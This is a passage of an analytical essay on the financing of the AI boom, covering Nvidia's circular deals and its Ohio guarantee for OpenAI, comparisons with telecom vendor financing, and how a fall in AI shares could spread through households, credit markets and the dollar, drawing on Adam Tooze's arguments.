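If they pay only $1 billion a year, the cloud company can keep its chips running but can't replace them, so it orders no more. The chip maker writes off its $10 billion stake, which turns its earlier profit of $7.5 billion into a loss of $2.5 billion, the cash it spent making the chips. The $150 billion of market value also disappears, because investors had expected the sales to continue. That loss to shareholders is 60 times the chip maker's cash loss.

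Outside funding changes who loses money if the investment fails. In each stage of the OpenAI plan, Nvidia would have paid out $10 billion and received $30 billion for chips that, at the same margin, cost $7.5 billion to make. Even if its OpenAI shares became worthless, Nvidia would have finished $12.5 billion ahead in cash, while whoever supplied the other $40 billion would have been much worse off.

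### What became of the deals

Nvidia and OpenAI did not carry out the $100 billion plan. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in a funding round with other investors. By July it was discussing a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio and $350 billion in financing for chips, according to Constantin (2026), *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*.

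The guarantee Nvidia signed in August was much smaller. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) describes Nvidia as agreeing to "spend" up to $105 billion, but Nvidia may never have to pay anything. Dina (2026) explains the terms in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. SB Energy will build and own the campus, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent, and if it can't find one, it must try to sell the site. Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall. If it had guaranteed a value of $10 billion and the site sold for $7 billion, it would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has promised to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, though it might not be able to if it is bankrupt.

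The guaranteed value also includes some of the cost of power and transmission, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. In return for the guarantee, Nvidia becomes the only chip supplier for the first phase and receives a stake in SB Energy. Tully wrote in November 2025 that Nvidia had not used its own balance sheet to back OpenAI's debts, but nine months later the company had accepted part of that risk.

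The other deals have changed less. CoreWeave was among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newest systems in 2026, and Nvidia announced that it was expanding their collaboration. OpenAI remains CoreWeave's customer, and Tully reports that CoreWeave borrowed at more than 8 percent to finance part of the work. Oracle has to build much of its capacity before OpenAI pays for it, and its borrowing has also become expensive. AMD was due to deliver the first gigawatt of chips in the second half of 2026. That delivery would give OpenAI its first AMD shares.

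Nvidia has become a major shareholder in other companies. In July 2026 it held stakes worth about $99 billion, including $48 billion in private companies, up from less than $4 billion a year earlier. *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's online map of the circular deals, calls the whole $99 billion "stakes in its customers". That overstates it, because the total includes companies such as the chip maker Intel, and some of it comes from rising share prices rather than money Nvidia invested.

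### Lucent's loans

Suppliers also financed their customers during the telecom boom, when Lucent, Nortel and Motorola lent young telecom companies money to buy their equipment. The manufacturers counted the sales as revenue and later wrote off many of the loans. Lucent, for instance, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which built wireless networks for offices and went bankrupt in 2001.

Tully argues that Nvidia's deals are different because the telecom companies were piling up equipment they didn't use. The financing also differs. Lucent was owed money and could lose it when a customer defaulted. Nvidia mostly bought shares in 2025, which can't default, but if a customer failed, its shareholders would be paid only after its creditors. The Ohio guarantee has moved Nvidia closer to Lucent's position, although Nvidia is guaranteeing property and power rather than lending money for chips.

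### Is Nvidia relieving a shortage?

Defenders of the deals say that customers want more computing than anyone can supply, and that Nvidia is helping them build it. Nvidia's accounts support the claim about demand. Customers paid it $15.6 billion in advance in the first half of its financial year, twice as much as a year earlier, whereas Lucent's customers needed credit. Nvidia's inventory of finished chips and systems fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion between January and July, even as sales rose. A company struggling to find buyers would probably have to cut its prices, but Nvidia still keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after production costs, although it expects that to slip to 71 or 72 cents this winter.

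But a shortage of chips doesn't prove that end users will pay enough for what the chips produce, because companies spending investors' money can also cause a shortage.

Defenders also say the deals are small. Francis quotes Huang telling a conference in September that they are not circular because Nvidia puts "a little bit of money in, and a lot of money comes back". In the quarter to July, Nvidia added $13.1 billion of shares in private companies and had revenue of $96.2 billion. Even if every dollar invested had come back as an order, the investments would have paid for only about 14 percent of Nvidia's sales. A year earlier, the share was under 1 percent.

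A small investment by Nvidia can support much larger chip sales when lenders and other investors provide the rest of the money. If each dollar from Nvidia supported three dollars of chip purchases, as in the OpenAI plan, $13.1 billion would support about two-fifths of the quarter's sales. That is an upper limit, because some of the companies are not customers and others would have bought chips anyway.

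Nvidia's sales figures by type of customer don't show how much it depends on companies it funds. In the quarter to October, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, while smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The second group accounted for more than half of the growth. It includes CoreWeave, but also many companies not involved in circular deals. But some of the largest cloud companies' purchases depend on AI developers that Nvidia has invested in, such as Anthropic, which runs its Claude models partly on Nvidia systems in Microsoft's data centers.

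Nvidia could afford to pay the full $105 billion in Ohio, which is less than half of its profit over the past year. But it would have to pay if OpenAI defaulted, which is most likely when demand for AI computing is weak. Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shareholdings would probably be falling at the same time. The International Monetary Fund, in a report that Francis quotes, calls this "wrong-way risk". Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for parts and manufacturing capacity. Those commitments reached $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion three months earlier.

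## How a fall in AI shares could spread

A fall in AI shares first hurts the people who own them. It can reach others if shareholders spend less, if AI companies struggle to repay their debts, or if foreigners pull money out of the United States. Tooze's own argument is about the dollar. He has said a little about households and has mostly passed on other people's work about the debt.

### Households

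In *Alien v. Predator*, Tooze writes that the poorest fifth of Americans keep 15 percent of their wealth in shares, twice the proportion in 1998, while the top 1 percent keep 50 percent or more. These figures cover all shares, not only those of AI companies. Tooze puts the poorest group's "wealth" in quotation marks because they have so little.

Suppose a household in the poorest fifth has $10,000, including $1,500 in shares, and a household in the top 1 percent has $20 million, including $10 million in shares. If shares fall by 30 percent, the poorer household loses $450 and the richer one loses $3 million. The poorer household will probably buy much the same things as before, but the richer one may put off renovating a house, and the builder who loses that job could easily come from the poorest fifth. A crash would therefore threaten poor Americans mainly through their work.

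Economists usually estimate that people cut their yearly spending by a few cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. On November 5, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost $2.5 trillion in market value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). If Americans had owned all those shares and cut their spending by three cents per dollar, they would have spent $75 billion less over a year, or about a quarter of 1 percent of GDP. Spending would fall that much only if prices stayed down, because few people change their spending after one bad day.

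The economist Brad DeLong thinks the economy depends much more on AI optimism than this suggests. In *Yes: AI Is a Bubble* (2025), he wrote that without that optimism the United States would probably already have been in recession, because high share prices were raising consumption and data centers were raising investment. Furman's later estimate includes both effects and is only about 0.6 percent of GDP. An economy growing at a normal pace could lose that much without shrinking.

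Tooze is more interested in what would have to happen to justify the shares' price. He cites a scenario from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, in which workers' share of national income falls to 20 percent over forty years. He calls it extreme but says investors are betting trillions of dollars on it. That overstates what investors need, because someone who buys Nvidia at 18 times its earnings can do well if its present profits last, even if workers' share of income doesn't fall.

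If the scenario came true, though, owning shares would do little for the poorest fifth. The household in the example owns $1,500 of shares. If they tripled in value, the household would gain $3,000, which would not replace much lost pay.

### Bonds, private credit and borrowing off the balance sheet

Until recently, people who bought corporate bonds had little exposure to technology shares. The largest borrowers in the US investment-grade market, where companies with good credit ratings sell bonds, were mostly banks and telecom companies. The investment firm Apollo forecasts that half of the ten largest will be hyperscalers by 2030. Tooze shared the *Financial Times* report on this forecast in *AI in the bond market*, one of his collections of links, without giving his own opinion.

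Many bond funds copy an index that gives the most weight to the biggest borrowers. As hyperscalers borrow more, these funds buy more of their debt, including with the money of cautious savers who chose bonds to balance their shares. These savers can lose money even if no company defaults. For example, if investors start to demand a 7 percent return, the price of a ten-year bond that pays $50 a year on $1,000 falls to about $860.

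Such losses would be painful, but they would not by themselves cause a run like the one in 2008. Someone who owns a ten-year Microsoft bond can sell it to another investor but cannot make Microsoft repay it next week. Microsoft also earns money from businesses that long predate the AI boom.

Smaller companies such as CoreWeave are more vulnerable because they have to keep borrowing to build. Investors can insure against a company's default with a credit default swap, whose price rises when default looks more likely. In October 2026 the price of these swaps for CoreWeave and similar companies rose sharply within a few weeks, and the worry spread to their shares. The Chinese site Wallstreetcn reported this in 张's article *野村：美元最大的新风险* ("Nomura: the dollar's biggest new risk"). If these companies cannot afford to borrow, they will order fewer chips, which will hurt Nvidia.

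Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly to companies. It is harder to follow because the loans rarely trade, so nobody sees a price fall when a borrower weakens. A lender may report a loan at close to its full value until the borrower misses a payment.

Some companies also borrow through separate entities. Suppose a technology company wants a $10 billion data center. An investment fund sets up a new company with $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion from private lenders. The new company builds the data center and rents it to the technology company, which does not report the $9 billion as its own borrowing. Five years later the technology company leaves. The new company still owes $7 billion, but the building and its aging chips sell for only $4 billion, so the lenders lose $3 billion.

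If the technology company had guaranteed the property's value, as Nvidia has done in Ohio, it would have to pay the $3 billion itself. Hyperscalers might therefore have to pay more than the total debts on their balance sheets.

Central banks have begun to treat AI as a possible source of financial trouble. In May 2026 the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) named financial stability as one of three channels through which AI affects the economy, alongside inflation and long-run structural change. *Progress and peril*, the BIS report that Tooze drew on, describes AI spending as an important reason for America's unexpectedly strong growth and says that Asian suppliers of chips and other equipment benefited too. Those suppliers would also be among the first to suffer if the spending stopped, since most of the money for computers goes abroad.

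AI companies' borrowing may already be raising the US government's borrowing costs. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, with Apollo's chief economist Torsten Sløk, Patterson and Mallaby link it to Treasury yields close to levels last seen before the 2008 crisis. When companies and the government compete for the same savings, both may have to offer higher interest. But the government's own deficits and war in the Middle East have also pushed yields up. If AI companies stopped borrowing, their part of the pressure on yields would ease and Treasury prices might rise.

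### The profit dollar

In the 2000s, foreign governments with trade surpluses put much of the money into US Treasury bonds as a safe reserve for emergencies. Tooze (2026) argues in *How stable is the profit dollar in an age of “speedball capitalism”?* that this period is over. Foreigners have become less willing to accumulate US government debt, while US shares have outperformed other countries' shares for years. Shares therefore account for more and more of the growth in foreigners' holdings. Tooze calls a dollar held for returns like these a "profit dollar".

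His main evidence comes from Lee Hardman, an analyst at the Japanese bank MUFG. In the year to May 2026 foreigners bought $904 billion more US shares than they sold, and private investors accounted for $781 billion of that. Net purchases of shares rose to $1,009.6 billion in the year to August, and foreigners also bought a net $464.1 billion of US corporate bonds, according to EconoTimes' *MUFG Says Dollar Is Vulnerable to an AI Sentiment Reversal* (2026).

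These figures leave two gaps in the argument. First, rising prices account for some of the shift from bonds to shares. If foreigners own $10 trillion of US shares and prices rise 20 percent, their holdings grow by $2 trillion without any new purchases. Second, the purchase figures cover American shares in general. Hardman infers that AI drives the purchases, which is plausible when AI companies make up so much of the market, but the totals cannot show how many buyers would have bought American shares anyway.

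Tooze next considers how these investors would behave in a crisis. They have been able to count on the dollar rising when markets panic, which reduces their losses. Suppose a German investor owns American shares that fall 20 percent. If the dollar rises 5 percent against the euro, the investor loses 16 percent in euros. If the dollar instead falls 5 percent, the investor loses 24 percent.

An investor who fears the second outcome has a reason to sell early. To take the money home, the investor sells shares for dollars and then dollars for euros, which lowers both share prices and the dollar. This adds to other foreigners' losses, and they may sell too. Tooze compares this with an emerging market in trouble, where investors sell shares, bonds and the currency together. He quotes a Reuters report in which Erik Nelson, a currency strategist at Wells Fargo, likewise compares the AI money to the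 "hot money" that rushes in and out of such countries.

The dollar rose in 2008 because European banks owed dollars and had to buy them at any price. A foreign pension fund that owns Nvidia shares has usually not borrowed dollars to buy them, so it can sell the shares and then sell the dollars it receives. This is the best reason to think that the dollar would not rise in an AI crash. But a crash that spread to heavily indebted institutions could start another scramble for dollars, as happened in 2008 and March 2020.

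The comparison with emerging markets is weakest for government bonds. Investors expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates if AI spending collapses, and lower rates make existing Treasuries more valuable. Rate cuts would also weaken the dollar, because savers would earn less on it. Shares, hyperscaler bonds and the dollar could therefore fall together while Treasuries rose. Treasuries would fall too only if investors started to doubt the US government's finances or expect higher inflation.

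Tooze's title also introduces the phrase "speedball capitalism". A speedball is a mixture of a stimulant and a sedative, usually cocaine and heroin. The phrase may mean that the AI boom both stimulates and sedates American capitalism. In *Malign coincidence*, Tooze had earlier called AI an obsession for the technology companies but a "distraction and a bromide" for the rest of American business, and a bromide is a sedative. That passage fits the metaphor well but does not use the phrase, so the connection is a guess.

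### What happened in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, closed at a record on October 6. By the middle of the month investors were worrying about AI companies' debts, and technology shares fell in New York and Asia. New figures showed high inflation, which would normally push Treasury yields up, but ActionForex's *AI Credit Fears Eclipse Hot CPI as Treasury Yields Reverse* (2026) reports that yields turned back down as fears about AI debt outweighed the inflation figures. Lower yields mean higher prices, so Treasuries were protecting investors as usual. The dollar didn't protect them because people looking for safety had stopped buying it.

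AI shares came under pressure again in the week before Tooze's essay, and investors moved into the Japanese yen and the Swiss franc. The dollar rose only slightly against the euro, and the Chinese news agency 财联社, in *华尔街警惕美元“假避险”，AI叙事瓦解之时，恐是全球资本踩踏之日？* (2026), attributed that rise mainly to unrest in France, which had weakened the euro. Tooze was therefore right that investors had become less inclined to turn to the dollar for safety, but the dollar had not fallen along with shares and bonds.

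Shares fell more sharply on November 5, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent in a day and ended nearly 12 percent below its October record. Nvidia fell 9 percent and AMD 17 percent. The Dow Jones index lost more than 1,800 points, according to *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026).

Twelve days later, in *Top Links 1288 Is the profit dollar for real?*, Tooze (2026) described the dollar as "riding high v the Euro despite wobbles over AI", even though foreigners had had a good opportunity to abandon it. Shares, bonds and the currency did not fall together in either month.

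Shares, Treasuries and the dollar all fell for several days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. In August 2026, with shares still heading for their October record, Tooze noted that Treasury yields were up and the dollar was down despite unprecedented intervention by the US Treasury. Both episodes had little to do with AI. They suggest that investors sell American bonds and the dollar together when they lose confidence in the US government, and that a loss of confidence in Nvidia may not be enough to make them do so.

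The autumn was also a short period to judge by. Nelson points out that the dollar stayed strong for almost two years after technology shares peaked in March 2000. It weakened only after WorldCom and other companies had failed and American credit markets were under strain. Investors in 2026 were still buying shares when prices dipped, and relatively high American interest rates gave them a reason to hold dollars. Dominic Bunning of the Japanese bank Nomura thinks a real withdrawal could take months or years.

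Nelson sees more danger now than in 2000. The dollar, adjusted for inflation and measured against the currencies of America's trading partners, has been above its long-run average for 12 years, the longest run since the data begin in 1973. Foreigners have also put more of their money into shares and corporate bonds, which they can sell quickly, and less into factories and other businesses. In 2000 the US government had a budget surplus, but it now has a large deficit and less room to spend its way out of a slump. Nelson would start to worry about the dollar if a fall in shares led to credit and growth problems specific to the United States.

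### The "malign coincidence"

Tooze thinks the boom also depends on an alliance between the AI companies and the Trump administration. In September 2025 he called the alliance a "malign coincidence" because the two sides want different things but are both in a hurry. The companies believe that whoever builds the most capable AI in the next few years will decide the long-term future. Trump's allies want to remake American institutions before his term ends. Both therefore act as if everything will be settled by 2028 and pay little attention to the years just after.

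Tooze argues that the companies have plenty of money and mostly need Washington not to interfere. In return, the administration gets a boom that distracts from its trade policy and its attacks on American institutions. He quotes the *Financial Times* columnist Gillian Tett as saying that AI lets chief executives discuss an uncertain future with investors without mentioning Trump.

He stresses that neither side really needs the other. He sketches four outcomes, which he leaves unlabelled, depending on whether Trump's movement keeps power and whether AI delivers what its builders promise. He wonders whether the alliance will last if both succeed. He also asks what a Democratic comeback would look like "amidst the wreckage of a deflated AI boom".

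Tooze expected the outcomes to start to emerge as soon as 2026, and warned that the midterms might go badly for Trump. They did, and investors sold AI shares because they expected the Democrats to regulate AI more strictly and slow the construction of data centers. The four-box sketch treats politics and technology as separate gambles, but investors evidently thought they were connected, which supports Tooze's claim that AI companies need a friendly government.

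The timing leaves some doubt about the cause of the sell-off. On November 4, the day after the vote, the stock market had its best day in three months, according to Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Investors either took a day to think about the result or also had other reasons to sell, such as worries about funding.

### Can anyone afford to stop?

When Tooze rejected the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, he repeated his colleague Esteban Actis's point that winding down that project would not have crashed the stock market. Actis had also written that stopping the AI boom would bring down the American economy, and that nobody therefore has any incentive to slow it down.

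Today's share prices reflect the profits investors expect from more powerful AI and many more data centers. If a government seriously tried to slow development, investors would expect smaller profits and sell. Households, lenders and foreign shareholders would lose money, and voters would blame the government. A politician who foresees this may leave the companies alone even if they seem dangerous. As the boom goes on, more people own the companies' shares and debt, so stopping it would cause larger losses.

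Companies would also find it hard to stop on their own. A company that has borrowed to build data centers owes interest whether or not it trains another model, and its creditors expect it to keep growing, whereas a laboratory with government funding can pause and keep paying its staff.

Investors sold heavily on November 5 when stricter rules were only a prospect, which is some evidence for this. In September Tooze had shared a *Wall Street Journal* article saying that the US economy had never depended so much on construction by one industry. Actis's claim of economic collapse is much less convincing. In Furman's model, the end of the boom takes about half a percentage point off growth in the first year. Governments have caused larger slowdowns on purpose to bring down inflation.

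The best objection comes from the economic crisis of 2020, the subject of Tooze's book *Shutdown*. That spring, governments closed much of the world economy because they thought a virus was too dangerous, even though share prices were collapsing. They then supported workers and companies with public money, and central banks calmed the markets. If governments believed AI posed a comparable danger, a fall in Nvidia's shares would probably not stop them from acting.

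The comparison with 2020 is imperfect, because investors then expected business to resume, and share prices recovered within months. A lasting limit on AI would permanently destroy some of the expected profits. But Tooze's point about finance is more persuasive when the danger is uncertain, as it is now, than when most people agree it is urgent.

The Manhattan Project is also a poor example of something easy to stop. Its scientists began work because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on moral grounds, after learning that the Germans had no serious bomb program. The project had no shareholders or junk bonds, but it continued because governments and scientists had their own reasons to finish it. Rivalry with China could likewise keep AI development going even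 if AI companies had no debts.

Debt could even halt the race sooner. A government can fund a weapon for as long as taxpayers and lenders let it, but AI companies need investors to keep expecting profits. If investors lose confidence, construction could slow sharply without any political decision to slow it.
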